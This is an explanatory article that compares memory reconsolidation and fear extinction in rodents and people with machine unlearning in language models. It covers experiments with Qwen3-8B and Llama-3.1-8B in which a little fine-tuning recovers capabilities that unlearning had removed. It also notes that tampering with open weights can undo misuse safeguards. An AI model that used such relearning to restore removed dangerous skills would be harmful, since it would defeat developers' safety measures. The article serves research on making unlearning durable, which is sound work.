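# Memory reconsolidation and the durable editing of knowledge in neural networks

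## How brains and neural networks store and lose what they learn

Machine unlearning is the practice of changing a trained AI model so that it loses some chosen knowledge or skill and keeps the rest. Even after a model has been trained until it fails at the target subject, a little further training often brings the ability back. Memory researchers face a related problem in animals and people, whose fears tend to come back after treatment has removed them. Some researchers think a process called reconsolidation offers a way to make the change permanent.

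The reconsolidation hypothesis is that returning a stored memory to an active state (reactivation) can make it unstable (destabilization), after which it must stabilize again (reconsolidation) to last. A drug or new experience that arrives while the memory is unstable might weaken the old memory itself. A separate and much newer question is whether something similar happens in artificial networks, so that activating knowledge before editing it makes the edit harder to undo.

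Edits to a language model can be partly undone with little training. In *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, Proud and Fram (2026) retrained part of one of the 36 layers in Qwen3-8B, a freely downloadable language model with about 8 billion parameters. In each of five runs, they continued until the model lost more than half of its success rate at writing working Perl programs, while its performance on Python, Bash and general text stayed within the limits they had set for side effects. They then trained the edited models on eight examples, and all five regained at least half of the lost performance.

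Developers have legal reasons to remove some knowledge from a model permanently. Training data from the web contain personal information and copyrighted text, which a model can memorize and reproduce. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, cites legal action that has already resulted. Italy's data-protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024, though a court later overturned the decision, and several newspapers have sued OpenAI and Microsoft over the alleged use of their content.

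Safety is the other reason, and it matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. A company that runs a model on its own computers can filter requests and watch for misuse. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) points out that users can trivially disable such filters and tamper with the model once its parameters are public. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) says that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can undo researchers' techniques for making open models resist misuse. No edit can make recovery impossible, since an attacker with enough computing power could train a new model from scratch. Proud and Fram therefore aim only to make recovery as difficult as possible without destroying useful related skills.

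### Conditioned fear and the memory trace

Much of the animal evidence on reconsolidation comes from Pavlovian fear conditioning, in which an experimenter plays a tone to a rat and follows it with a brief foot shock. After a few pairings, the tone alone makes the rat freeze. *Age-specific sex effects in extinction of conditioned fear in rodents* defines freezing as the absence of all movement except breathing. Experimenters infer a fear memory from this behaviour, but a rat that does not freeze may still have the memory.

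In studies of people, the cue is usually a coloured shape or a picture of a coloured lamp, and the outcome is a mild electric shock, a scream or a loud noise. Researchers often measure the skin conductance response, a small rise in the skin's electrical conductivity as a person begins to sweat. They also measure the strength of the startle reflex and ask people to rate how likely the shock is. Most experimenters also show a second cue that never comes before a shock. They count only the extra response to the cue paired with the shock as conditioned fear, as *A systematic review of spontaneous recovery in human fear conditioning* (Anderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains in its survey of 242 studies.

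A new memory is fragile. Over the following hours, changes in the synapses, the connections between neurons, stabilize it in a process called consolidation. Drugs that stop cells from making new proteins weaken many memories when given soon after training, although some memories have survived heavy doses. A slower reorganization across brain regions continues for weeks to years. The memory trace, or engram, is the lasting physical change that stores the memory. The basolateral amygdala, a group of cells deep in the temporal lobe, plays a critical part in conditioned fear. Reconsolidation, if it occurs, is a further round of stabilization in a memory that has already been consolidated.

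### Extinction and the return of fear

Repeating the tone without the shock makes the freezing decline. This is extinction, and it is the laboratory model of exposure therapy, in which a patient meets the feared thing again and again without coming to harm. The natural explanation is that the link between tone and shock wears away. The Rescorla–Wagner model, a classic theory of conditioning from 1972, puts this in one line. Let V be the strength of the link, and let λ be 1 on a trial with a shock and 0 on a trial without one. In its simplest form, the model has V change after each trial by

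ΔV = α(λ − V),

where α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. Conditioning drives V up towards 1. With α = 0.2, each tone without a shock then multiplies V by 0.8, and twenty of them leave about 1% of it. An animal that worked this way would end up almost the same as one that had never received a shock after the tone.

Extinction does not erase the learned link in animals, as shown by the return of the extinguished response. Bouton (2002), in *Context, Ambiguity, and Unlearning*, reviews four ways this happens. *The computational nature of memory modification* describes the prediction that extinction erases the link as the main weakness of the Rescorla–Wagner model and many models like it.

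An extinguished response can return simply with time. Pavlov noticed this happening after a rest and named it spontaneous recovery. In Bouton's laboratory, the response on the first test trial after a delay could be as strong as it was at the end of conditioning, though it was usually weaker on the second trial. Researchers typically wait about 24 hours before testing for spontaneous recovery in people.

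A change of place also brings the response back, an effect known as renewal. The experimenter conditions the rat in one chamber, extinguishes the fear in a second and returns the rat to the first, where it freezes again. More extinction trials do not prevent renewal. Bouton and a colleague gave rats eight conditioning trials and then 84 extinction trials. The fear disappeared after about 20 extinction trials but still returned in the original chamber. Other laboratories have found renewal after more than 160 extinction trials. A third chamber that the rat associates with neither phase produces weaker renewal, so leaving the place of extinction is sometimes enough to bring the fear back.

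In reinstatement, the experimenter delivers a few shocks without the tone after extinction, and the tone evokes fear again when tested, often a day later. In Bouton's experiments, this happened only if the shocks came in the same chamber as the later test, which suggests that the rat had learned to expect danger there. Finally, the experimenter can pair the cue with its outcome again and measure how fast the response returns. Rabbits whose learned eye-blink response had been extinguished relearned it significantly faster than rabbits learned to blink to a new cue.

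Bouton proposes that extinction leaves the first memory in place and adds a second one, that the tone is now safe. The cue becomes ambiguous, like a word with two meanings, and which meaning comes to mind depends on the surroundings. The second memory depends more on the place and time of learning than the first does, which is why the fear tends to return when circumstances change. In experiments that support this rather directly, Cody Brooks gave rats a brief extra signal during extinction and repeated it just before the final test. This reminder of extinction reduced both spontaneous recovery and renewal. If extinction had destroyed the fear memory, there would have been no fear for the signal to reduce.

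Extinction is itself a form of learning, so it also needs consolidation. *Retrieval-Dependent Mechanisms Affecting Emotional Memory Persistence* reviews evidence that extinction depends on protein synthesis and, for Pavlovian memories, on the basolateral amygdala, which is also involved in reconsolidation. A drug that blocks protein synthesis could therefore interfere with either process, with opposite effects on fear.

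### Weights, gradients and unlearning

An artificial neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights, which make up most or all of its parameters. When the network receives an input, it multiplies and adds through successive layers, and the intermediate results are called activations. The weights are the counterpart of the memory trace in that they store what the network has learned. Activations last only while the network processes the input. Asking an ordinary language model a question changes its activations but not its weights.

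Training changes a network's weights to reduce its loss. The loss function scores how bad each output is with a single number. For a language model, the loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that actually came next. The gradient lists how fast the loss would change as each weight increases. Training repeatedly moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the loss. Fine-tuning applies the same procedure to an already trained model, usually with far less data.

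The Rescorla–Wagner rule, which describes extinction, is equivalent to gradient descent on a single weight. If the weight is V and the loss is (λ − V)², the slope is −2(λ − V). Moving V against the slope by 0.1 times its value changes V by 0.2(λ − V), which is the Rescorla–Wagner rule with α = 0.2. A network with one weight therefore forgets when its training is reversed. A large model, however, spreads what it learns over many weights, most of which also serve other purposes, so training against one topic can suppress the output without removing the knowledge stored in those weights.

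To unlearn something, a developer normally prepares two collections of data. The forget set contains the material whose influence is to go, and the retain set contains material on which performance has to stay the same. Most methods then train the model to reduce a combined loss,

J = a·L_forget + b·L_retain,

where a and b set the balance between removing and preserving. The simplest choice for L_forget is the ordinary loss with its sign reversed, so that training makes the model worse at predicting the forget set; the field calls this gradient ascent. Proud and Fram used a different method for Perl, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU). It pushes the activations that Perl code produces towards a fixed random direction and holds those for other text close to their original values.

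Researchers disagree about what should count as "unlearning". In *Position*, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) want to reserve the word for cases where someone can list the exact training examples to remove and the result is nearly indistinguishable from a model retrained without them. By that standard, the Perl experiment is capability suppression, because nobody listed the documents from which Qwen3-8B learned Perl. They also make a reasonable criticism of how forgetting is evaluated. A common measure is how little a model's answers about the forget set overlap with the correct ones. A model that simply refuses those questions can bring the overlap close to zero, whereas a retrained model might still give partly correct answers. Still, the broader usage is now common, and developers who want to remove a dangerous skill rarely have a list of the training examples behind it.

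A relearning test takes an unlearned model, trains it further and measures how much of the removed knowledge returns, and how fast. The further training may use part of the forget set or apparently harmless material. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) made Llama-3.1-8B unlearn a body of cybersecurity knowledge, then retrained it on 80% of the material and tested it on the other 20%. They chose the 20% to share as little information as possible with the rest. Accuracy was 57.6% before unlearning, 28.7% after unlearning with RMU and 54.6% after relearning. The retraining data did not contain the answers to the test questions, so most of the recovered accuracy must have come from knowledge still in the weights.

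### Savings, baselines and erasure

Psychologists have measured hidden memory by relearning since the nineteenth century. Hermann Ebbinghaus, who studied his own memory for lists of nonsense syllables, defined savings as the share of the original learning time that a learner saves the second time:

Q = (L − L′)/L,

where L is the time it took to learn the list and L′ the time it takes to relearn it. Murre and Chessa (2022), in *Why Ebbinghaus’ savings method from 1885 is a very ‘pure’ measure*, give the plainest example: if relearning takes half as long, savings are 0.5. A person may recall nothing from a list and still relearn it quickly, so the measure can detect memories that a recall test misses. It also holds up well. In Murre and Dros (2015), in *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus’ Forgetting Curve*, one subject spent 70 hours learning and relearning lists at delays of up to 31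 days and got results similar to those of Ebbinghaus.

Savings can overstate how much knowledge remains, in networks as well as in people. People get better at memorizing syllables in general, so some of the gain on a second attempt may have nothing to do with the particular list. Ebbinghaus dealt with this by practising for a long time before he began. Similarly, a model that improves at Perl after fine-tuning on Perl examples may not be recovering old knowledge, because a model that was good at Python and had never seen Perl would presumably learn something from those examples too. Researchers can control for this with a never-taught baseline, which is an animal or model that never learned the target but receives the same later training as the treated one. Only recovery beyond that baseline counts as a sign of leftover knowledge.

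*Spectral Unlearning* (2026) reports an experiment in which models unlearned a tenth of a dataset and were then fine-tuned on a random tenth of what they had unlearned. The experiment tested how little of an answer's opening a model needed to complete the rest. A model trained only on the retain set went through the same relearning, and its score stayed low throughout. Such a comparison is seldom available for large commercial models because retraining from the start usually costs too much.

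Suppression stops a network from expressing knowledge it still stores, whereas erasure removes the stored knowledge. A model that has learned to reply "I don't know" to every question about a novelist, but still has the facts in its weights, has only suppressed them. If they were completely erased, the model would learn about him no faster than one never trained on his writing. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) studies the difference in a small network that reports which attributes are present in an input. Training reduces the output for one attribute, and the recovery test then adjusts only a constant that the network adds to that output. To count as recovery, the network must distinguish inputs that have the attribute from inputs that lack it, not just produce a larger output. In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang and Lee (2026) examined 12 unlearning methods in image classifiers and found that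 most had only suppressed the information, and that steering the activations of intermediate layers could restore it.

Relearning faster than the baseline is good evidence that something has survived, but slow relearning is much weaker evidence that nothing has. Bouton reports that rats sometimes reacquire an extinguished fear more slowly than they first learned it, especially after many extinction trials, even when other tests confirm that the original memory is intact. He attributes this to the memory of extinction, which keeps coming to mind and holds the fear back. Rats relearn the fear faster when they are moved to a different chamber.

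## Reactivating a memory to make it changeable

Extinction leaves the original fear memory in place, so a lasting treatment would probably have to change that memory directly. To attempt this, experimenters who study reconsolidation typically train an animal, wait at least a day for the memory to consolidate, give a brief reminder, and apply a treatment such as a drug shortly before or after it. The next day they test whether the animal still responds to the cue. If the response has weakened or disappeared, they call the result post-reactivation amnesia, a term that describes the behaviour without specifying its cause. Disrupted reconsolidation is one possible cause, and Beckers and Kindt (2017), in *Memory Reconsolidation Interference as an Emerging Treatment for Emotional Disorders*, consider "memory reconsolidation interference" a somewhat unfortunate label. The case for reconsolidation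 depends on control groups that make other causes less likely.

### Electroconvulsive shock after a reminder

Misanin, Miller and Lewis published the first such experiment in 1968. They used electroconvulsive shock, a current through the brain strong enough to cause a seizure. Researchers already knew that the shock could cause amnesia for what an animal had just learned, but had no effect on the memory if they gave it several hours later. This difference was some of the main evidence for consolidation.

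The experimenters taught rats to fear a burst of white noise by following it with a foot shock. Some rats received the electroconvulsive shock straight after training and later showed no fear of the noise, as consolidation theory predicted. Others received it a day after training, without hearing the noise again, and stayed afraid. Another group heard the noise on the second day, with no foot shock, and received the electroconvulsive shock immediately afterwards. On the third day these rats showed no fear of the noise, like the rats treated straight after training.

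The last two groups had memories of the same age and received the same current. Only the reminder differed. If a day of consolidation had made the memory permanently safe from the current, hearing the noise again should not have mattered.

The result caused much debate, but other laboratories had difficulty establishing the effect. As Beckers and Kindt recount, amnesia from treatment after a reminder was often weaker and shorter-lived than amnesia from treatment after training, and the memory sometimes came back. Researchers occasionally saw recovery after treating new memories too, so it was not unique to reminded memories. Electroconvulsive shock also disturbs the whole brain, which made it difficult to tell what it had disrupted or where. Researchers treated the finding as a puzzle for consolidation theory and gave little thought to its clinical use for about thirty years. *Electroconvulsive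 Shock Does Not Impair the Reconsolidation of Cued and Contextual Pavlovian Threat Memory* (2020) reports a failure to produce the effect, so even the original method remains in doubt.

Interest began to return in the late 1990s. Przybyslawski and Sara proposed in 1997 that reconsolidation, like consolidation, depends on new proteins. Their proposal fitted the 1968 result into consolidation theory, because a reminder would start a second round of a process the theory already described.

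### Blocking protein synthesis in the amygdala

The experiment that made reconsolidation a major research topic began in Joseph LeDoux's New York laboratory. In *Manipulating Memory*, LeDoux recalls that Karim Nader, then a postdoctoral researcher, came to him in 1999 with a plan to test a theory that was still controversial. Nader, Glenn Schafe and LeDoux published the results in 2000. *Memory reconsolidation in aversive and appetitive settings* (2013) credits the study with the field's later growth, because it showed that a drug delivered to one small part of the brain could disrupt an old fear memory.

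The drug was anisomycin, which stops cells from making new proteins. The laboratory had already found that infusing it into the lateral and basal nuclei of the amygdala shortly after fear conditioning prevented the memory from consolidating. Nader and his colleagues used the same drug in the same place on a memory that had already consolidated. They conditioned rats to fear a tone, played the tone again a day later without a shock, and infused anisomycin shortly afterwards. The rats' fear was intact when tested about four hours later but much weaker a day after the reminder, as *The surprising subtleties of changing fear memory* (2018) describes.

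Anisomycin is toxic, so the most important comparison was with rats that received the infusion without a reminder. If the drug had injured the amygdala or erased any fear memory stored there, these rats should also have lost their fear of the tone, but they stayed afraid. The amnesia therefore required both the drug and the reminder.

The result at four hours is evidence against another explanation, that the drug left the rats unable to hear the tone or to freeze. Such rats should have failed the early test too, probably more severely, because the infusion was more recent. The delay in the amnesia also matches what happens to new memories. An animal given a protein-synthesis inhibitor after training typically remembers for a few hours but has forgotten by the next day. Presumably the synapses can work for a while without new protein but cannot keep the changes that store the memory.

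Another group of rats received the drug six hours after the reminder and showed no amnesia. The reminder had therefore made the memory vulnerable only for a limited time, often called the reconsolidation window. This result also makes it unlikely that leftover anisomycin was suppressing fear on the final test, because the delayed group had received the drug more recently and still froze.

The drug might have worked only because a day-old memory had not finished consolidating, so the experimenters gave other rats the reminder 14 days after training. The drug caused amnesia again, which clearly rules out unfinished consolidation at the synapses. The slower reorganization across brain regions could still have been under way, but this explanation is less likely because conditioned fear seems to stay in the amygdala.

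Another possibility is that the drug affected something the rats learned during the reminder. A tone without a shock is also an extinction trial, but blocking extinction should have left the rats more afraid. The rats might also have learned to fear the place where they heard the tone, but preventing that learning would not explain why they stopped responding to the tone itself.

Together, these controls are good evidence that the reminder made an established memory vulnerable again. They cannot show whether the drug destroyed the memory trace or only made it inaccessible, because a rat would freeze less in either case. The finding is also less dependable than its influence suggests. Luyten, Schnell and colleagues (2021) failed to produce the amnesia with drugs that reached the whole body (*Lack of drug-induced post-retrieval amnesia for auditory fear memories in rats*).

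### Active and inactive memories

The experiment changed what researchers thought made a memory vulnerable. In the traditional account, only new memories are fragile. Nader (2003) set out an alternative in which memories alternate between an active state, where treatments can disrupt them, and an inactive state, where they cannot. Learning puts a memory into the active state, and a reminder can do the same weeks later. On this view, a memory's vulnerability depends much less on its age than on what the animal has just experienced.

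Lee, Nader and Schiller (2017), in *An update on memory reconsolidation updating*, point out that new learning, like drugs that cause amnesia, can interfere with both new and reactivated memories. People who reactivated a memory for a sequence of finger taps and then learned a second sequence became less accurate at the first. Other drugs strengthen a memory, whether given after training or after a reminder. All of these treatments work only when they come soon enough after the training or reminder.

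The strengthening effects are particularly useful evidence because a toxic drug might weaken a memory just by harming the neurons that store it, but harm is unlikely to strengthen one. *How Fear Memory is Updated* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2025) lists an experiment on protein kinase A, an enzyme that helps synapses change. Activating the enzyme in the rodent basolateral amygdala after a reminder increased later fear, and inhibiting it reduced later fear. This suggests that the reminder had started a process that could either strengthen or weaken the memory.

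### A proposed molecular sequence

Researchers have pieced together an account of what happens at the synapse during this process. It has four main steps, drawn from experiments on different tasks and brain regions, and nobody has observed a single memory going through all of them.

The sequence starts with NMDA receptors, which respond to glutamate, the brain's main excitatory transmitter. When a neuron is already active, these receptors let in calcium, which can trigger changes in the strength of its synapses. NMDA receptors that contain the protein GluN2B seem to be necessary for destabilization. Rats given ifenprodil, a drug that blocks this type of receptor, in the basolateral amygdala before a reminder still show fear during the reminder, but their memories become resistant to drugs that would otherwise cause amnesia.

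The next step in destabilization is protein breakdown. Cells mark unwanted proteins with chains of a small molecule called ubiquitin, and a structure called the proteasome breaks them down. The idea is that a synapse has to dismantle some of the proteins holding it in its current form before it can change. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that one type of ubiquitin chain becomes more common after animals retrieve a fear memory. That increase shows only that breakdown accompanies retrieval. To show that destabilization requires it, an experiment must block the breakdown and then test whether an amnesic drug still disrupts the memory.

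Researchers also think the synapse exchanges some of its AMPA receptors. These receptors carry most of the fast signals between neurons, so their number and type largely determine how strong a synapse is. In the proposed exchange, receptors that admit calcium replace receptors that do not as the memory destabilizes, and the synapse reverses the exchange as the memory restabilizes.

Drug experiments support a role for AMPA receptors but don't establish this order of events. In studies that Chen and colleagues list, blocking AMPA receptors in the lateral amygdala after a reminder reduced rats' later fear. Another drug, which stops neurons from withdrawing AMPA receptors from the synapse, strengthened contextual fear in mice, even when experimenters gave it a day after the reminder, long after the reconsolidation window should have closed. The drug may therefore have a more general effect on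 how synapses maintain memories.

Finally, the neuron makes new proteins that restabilize the memory. Anisomycin blocks this step. NMDA receptors appear to take part here too, but the relevant type contains GluN2A instead of GluN2B. A drug that blocked both types could therefore protect a memory or weaken it, depending on which step it interrupted. Propranolol, a common blood-pressure drug, may interfere with restabilization less directly than anisomycin, because it blocks receptors that help start protein synthesis.

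To make a protein, a cell normally copies a gene into RNA and uses the RNA as a template. After a reminder, neurons in the amygdala and hippocampus increase the activity of several genes involved in synaptic change. But restabilization may not always need new RNA. One inhibitor of RNA synthesis, alpha-amanitin, reduced rats' later fear of a cue in the studies that Chen and colleagues collected. Another, actinomycin D, did not affect contextual fear in the amygdala, although the protein synthesis inhibitor anisomycin reduced it. Perhaps neurons can sometimes make the necessary proteins from RNA they already have.

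### Protecting a memory by keeping it stable

If this account is right, blocking destabilization should protect a memory from drugs that prevent restabilization, because those drugs cannot affect a memory that never became unstable. Alfei, De Gruy and colleagues (2021) tested this prediction in *Apparent reconsolidation interference without generalized amnesia*, using ifenprodil and midazolam, a sedative that strengthens the brain's main inhibitory signal. Earlier experiments had shown that midazolam could weaken rats' fear of a place if the rats received it soon after a reminder.

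The researchers put 72 rats in a chamber for a minute and then gave each two foot shocks. The next day, the rats spent two minutes without shocks in a second chamber, similar enough to the first to frighten them but with different walls, lighting and smell. Fifteen minutes before this reminder, half the rats received ifenprodil and the other half salt water. Immediately after it, half of each group received midazolam and the rest salt water. A day later, the researchers returned all the rats to the second chamber and measured how long they froze.

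Midazolam reduced freezing by about three-quarters of a standard deviation in rats that had not received ifenprodil, but it made almost no difference in rats that had. Ifenprodil had not changed how much the rats froze during the reminder, so it did not protect the memory by preventing recall. Ifenprodil alone also did not change their fear the next day. These results suggest that the rats given ifenprodil retrieved the memory but that it stayed stable, so midazolam could not disrupt it.

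The statistical support is weaker than this pattern suggests. To show that ifenprodil changed the effect of midazolam, the researchers needed a significant interaction between the two drugs, but theirs fell short of the usual threshold (p = 0.07). A more direct comparison favours their interpretation, since among the rats that received midazolam, those given ifenprodil beforehand froze significantly more. The experiment is still worth repeating with more animals.

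Alfei and colleagues also ran controls much like those in the amygdala experiment. Rats given midazolam immediately after the reminder showed less fear than rats given it six hours later. The effect was absent three and a half hours after the reminder but present the next day. Another possible explanation was that the rats had formed a new memory of the second chamber and midazolam had stopped it from consolidating. To test this, the team gave other rats midazolam straight after their original training, and it did not impair their memory of that training. This makes the new-memory explanation less likely, although learning from a shock that a place is dangerous may differ from learning about a similar place without one.

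The result of a separate experiment fits poorly with the simplest version of the reconsolidation hypothesis. Rats treated with midazolam after the reminder froze less than untreated rats in the second chamber, but just as much in the chamber where they had been shocked. If midazolam had damaged the original memory, their fear should have fallen in both chambers. The timing of the amnesia was consistent with disrupted reconsolidation, but the original fear memory apparently remained usable.

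The ifenprodil experiment also illustrates why researchers separate reactivation from destabilization. A rat that freezes at a reminder has retrieved its memory, but *Memory destabilization is critical for the success of the reactivation–extinction procedure* stresses that not every reactivation makes a memory unstable. Researchers usually test for destabilization by giving a treatment inside the reconsolidation window and comparing it with the same treatment outside it. They are then inferring destabilization from the amnesia it is supposed to explain. If no amnesia follows, the memory may have stayed stable, or the drug may have failed to disrupt an unstable memory. Lee and colleagues therefore call for biological markers that would show destabilization without relying on how the animal behaves the next day.

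## Predicting when a reminder will change the old memory

Not every reminder destabilizes a memory, and a long one can start extinction instead, so anyone trying to change the old memory needs to predict what a given reminder will do. Researchers have named several boundary conditions, the circumstances said to decide whether a reminder destabilizes a memory, and have built models to explain them. According to most of this work, a reminder should differ from the original experience, but not too much.

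### Reminder length, memory strength, age and surprise

How long a reminder has to last depends on the original training. Treanor, Brown and colleagues (2017), in *Can Memories of Traumatic Experiences or Addiction Be Erased or Modified?*, describe experiments from Alfei's laboratory that show this. The experimenters put rats in a chamber and shocked them after either one minute or five. Three days later they returned the rats to the chamber for different lengths of time, without a shock, and then gave them midazolam or salt water.

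In rats shocked after one minute in the chamber, midazolam had no effect following a 30-second reminder but caused amnesia following a two-minute one. In rats shocked after five minutes, a two-minute reminder was too short, but a six-minute one worked. The reminder seems to work only if the rat stays in the chamber past the moment when it expects the shock. A much longer stay of 15 minutes produced extinction instead in the rats shocked after one minute.

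Strong memories are usually harder to disrupt. In experiments by Suzuki's team, mice given more training stayed afraid even after a reminder and a drug that blocks protein synthesis, although a longer reminder made their memories vulnerable to the drug. Most such studies measure strength by the number of shocks during training, but Treanor and colleagues doubt that this is a good measure. Under the Rescorla–Wagner rule with α = 0.2, ten pairings bring the link between tone and shock to 0.89 of its maximum and twenty bring it to 0.99, so doubling the training strengthens the link by only about a tenth.

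Suzuki's team also found that older memories needed a longer reminder. With anisomycin, a three-minute reminder caused amnesia for memories between one and three weeks old, but memories eight weeks old needed a ten-minute reminder. The age limit differed between laboratories. Treanor and colleagues cite rat studies in which such drugs no longer worked two to four weeks after training, whereas Nader's group had produced amnesia at 14 days.

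Prediction error, the difference between what a reminder leads the learner to expect and what happens, could explain why the reminder's length matters. A rat that leaves the chamber before the shock is due has no reason to be surprised. In *Prediction Error and Memory Reactivation*, Sinclair and Barense (2019) describe their own test of surprise in people. Volunteers watched 18 videos of events such as a baseball player hitting a home run. The next day they watched the videos again, but half stopped just before the expected outcome. They then saw new videos with similar content, and on the third day they recalled the originals.

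The volunteers mixed more details from the new videos into their memories of the interrupted ones, and more surprising interruptions produced more of these errors. In a control group that saw the new videos before the reminder, interruptions made no difference. The result supports a role for surprise, but it does not show that the old memory trace changed. As Sinclair and Barense discuss, people might have stored both videos intact and confused which details came from which.

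### Limbo between reconsolidation and extinction

*Retrieval-Dependent Mechanisms Affecting Emotional Memory Persistence* describes a gap between reminders short enough to trigger reconsolidation and those long enough to trigger extinction. Researchers gave rats drugs that raise or lower the activity of NMDA receptors, then played a tone the rats had learned to fear. The drugs altered the old memory when the session was brief and altered extinction when it was long. At an intermediate number of tones, they affected neither. If extinction began as soon as reconsolidation stopped, a drug that interferes with memory should always have some effect, weakening fear after a short reminder and, by blocking extinction, preserving it after a long one.

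Researchers call this intermediate state limbo. They have reported it in rats, crabs and people, though the laboratory that reported it in people later failed to reproduce the amnesia it had found after a single surprise. Alfei's experiments probably produced limbo in rats trained with the one-minute delay, which showed neither amnesia nor extinction after a six-minute reminder. Two minutes had been enough for amnesia, and 15 for extinction.

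A group average could also give a false impression of limbo. If an intermediate reminder destabilized the memory in half the rats and started extinction in the other half, a drug would reduce fear in some and preserve it in others, and the two effects might cancel out. Freezing scores in such a group should vary unusually widely. Molecular measurements are another way to check. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that during limbo, drugs acting on NMDA receptors do not alter levels of calcineurin, an enzyme that increases in the amygdala during extinction.

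Limbo makes it harder to correct a reminder that has failed. An experimenter who sees neither amnesia nor extinction can't assume that the reminder was too short, because it may already have been too long and produced limbo.

### A network that weakens mismatched connections

In *A Mismatch-Based Model for Memory Reconsolidation and Extinction in Attractor Networks* (2011), Osan, Tort and Amaral reproduced the switch from reconsolidation to extinction in a network of 100 simulated neurons. The network stores each memory as an attractor, a pattern of activity that it settles into when an input activates part of the pattern. Some neurons represent the chamber, others danger and others safety. The fear memory links the chamber to danger, and extinction creates a new memory that links the chamber to safety. During a simulated reminder, the input starts close to the fear memory and shifts towards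 safety as the reminder continues.

Once the network has settled, its connections change according to

ΔW = −γW + HLP + MID.

W is the table of connection strengths, and γ makes them all decay a little. HLP stands for Hebbian learning plasticity, which strengthens connections between neurons that are active together. MID, mismatch-induced degradation, weakens the connections that made the network settle into a pattern different from its input. For a connection of strength w from an active chamber neuron to a danger neuron, the rule comes to

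Δw = −γw + S(2u − 1) + D(I − u),

where u is the danger neuron's activity and I is its input, both between 0 and 1. S and D set the rates of Hebbian learning and degradation. In most of the simulations γ is 0.15, S is 0.8, D is 1.25 and no connection can exceed 1. Anisomycin sets S to zero.

Suppose the connection starts at 1 and the reminder makes the danger neuron fully active. After a very short reminder, the input I still signals danger, so I is 1 and there is no mismatch. With anisomycin, the connection then decays only to 0.85. After a longer reminder, the input I might be 0.5. Without the drug, Hebbian learning adds 0.8 while degradation and decay remove 0.775, so the connection stays at its maximum. With the drug, nothing offsets the loss, and the connection falls to about 0.23. On this account, the reminder always somewhat damages the memory. The brain normally repairs this damage,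 and the drug causes amnesia by preventing the repair.

After a very long reminder, the input resembles safety so closely that the network no longer settles into the fear memory. The danger neurons stay silent, which matches their input, so no mismatch damages the old memory. An untreated network stores the new safety memory and its simulated freezing falls. Anisomycin prevents the new memory from forming, so the fear remains. In the full simulations, with reminder length on a scale from 0 to 10, the drug had little effect at 1, caused amnesia at 6 and preserved fear at 10. Stronger training shifted this pattern towards longer reminders, as it did in Suzuki's mice.

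Based on the model, it may also be possible to weaken a memory without drugs. If omitting the shock entirely is too large a mismatch, a very weak shock might keep the network in the fear memory while still contradicting it. Popik, Amorim and colleagues tested this in rats in *Shifting from fear to safety through deconditioning-update* (2020). One of the researchers, Olavo Amaral, had helped create the model. The team paired a tone with a 1-milliamp shock five times. Starting two days later, they played the tone three times a day for four days, either alone or with a 0.1-milliamp shock.

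The rats that received weak shocks froze less, and their fear stayed low in tests in the original chamber and about three weeks later. The rats that had heard the tone alone became afraid again on both tests. The groups also differed on these tests when the daily sessions began 40 days after a milder training, so the method worked for both a strong memory and an old one. Weak shocks without the tone did not reduce fear, which means the rats had not simply become used to being shocked. The shock had to be very weak, since 0.3 milliamps left the rats more afraid than no shock.

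The model fits these results well, but not others. Popik and colleagues gave some rats nimodipine, which blocks calcium channels that destabilization seems to need. Switching off degradation in the simulated network stops the weak-shock method from working but does not affect ordinary extinction, whereas nimodipine impaired both in the rats. The weak shocks also hindered extinction when the experimenters played 24 tones in a single session, which the model cannot explain because it does not represent time.

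Limbo is also hard to reconcile with the simulations, in which anisomycin's effect grows as the reminder gets longer until extinction begins, and then reverses. The drug should therefore cause the most amnesia just before extinction starts, but the limbo experiments found no drug effect at that point.

### Inferring hidden causes

In *The computational nature of memory modification*, Samuel Gershman, Marie Monfils, Kenneth Norman and Yael Niv treated the problem as one of inference. In their model, an animal explains its experience by guessing at latent causes, which are hidden situations that make certain events likely. A rat might infer one cause for the period when tones came with shocks and another for the period when they did not. It keeps a separate link between tone and shock for each cause.

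When something happens, the animal works out which cause is probably responsible by Bayes' rule:

P(cause | event) ∝ P(event | cause) × P(cause).

The probability before the event, P(cause), favours a small number of causes and causes that were active recently. A past trial counts towards its cause in proportion to 1 divided by the time since that trial, while a completely new cause has a fixed weight. Each link then changes by

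Δw = ηq(r − w),

where η is a learning rate, q is the probability that the link's cause is active, and r is 1 if a shock occurs and 0 if not. This is the Rescorla–Wagner rule multiplied by q. If the animal attributes the missing shock to the old cause, the old link weakens. If it infers a new cause, the old link stays almost as it was and a new memory forms. A drug that blocks protein synthesis multiplies each link by 1 − q, so it does the most damage to whichever memory is most active.

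A simplified example shows how the length of a reminder matters. Suppose that before the reminder the rat gives the old, dangerous cause a probability of 0.9 and a new cause 0.1. The chance of a tone without a shock is 0.1 under the old cause and 0.5 under the new one. After one such tone, the scores are 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the old cause and 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 for the new one, so the probability of the old cause is 0.09/0.14, or about 0.64. If a second tone also comes without a shock, and the same cause is responsible for both, the scores are 0.009 and 0.025, and the probability of the old cause falls to about 0.26.

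| Reminder | Probability of the old cause | Old link remaining after the drug |
|---|---|---|
| One tone, no shock | 0.64 | 36% |
| Two tones, no shocks | 0.26 | 74% |
| Three tones, no shocks | 0.07 | 93% |
| One tone with the usual shock | 0.94 | 6% |

A short reminder therefore exposes the old memory to the drug, and a longer one exposes mainly the new memory. The same calculation applies to a memory's strength and age. A strong memory makes a missing shock less likely under the old cause. If that chance is 0.02 instead of 0.1, a single unshocked tone lowers the old cause's probability to 0.26. An older memory starts with a lower probability, and if that is 0.6, one unshocked tone lowers it to 0.23.

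Gershman's team simulated all of these limits with one set of parameters rather than adjusting the model to fit each result. The model also accounts for an unexpected finding about timing. When animals received two reminders an hour apart, a protein-synthesis inhibitor given after the second did not disrupt their fear. With gaps of six hours, a day and a week, the same treatment left the animals steadily less fearful. The model probably attributes two unshocked tones close together to the same new cause, but is more likely to attribute a much later tone to the old one. Accounting for this finding is less impressive than predicting it, because the experimenters had already published the result, and the model no longer produces it with a different parameter for new causes.

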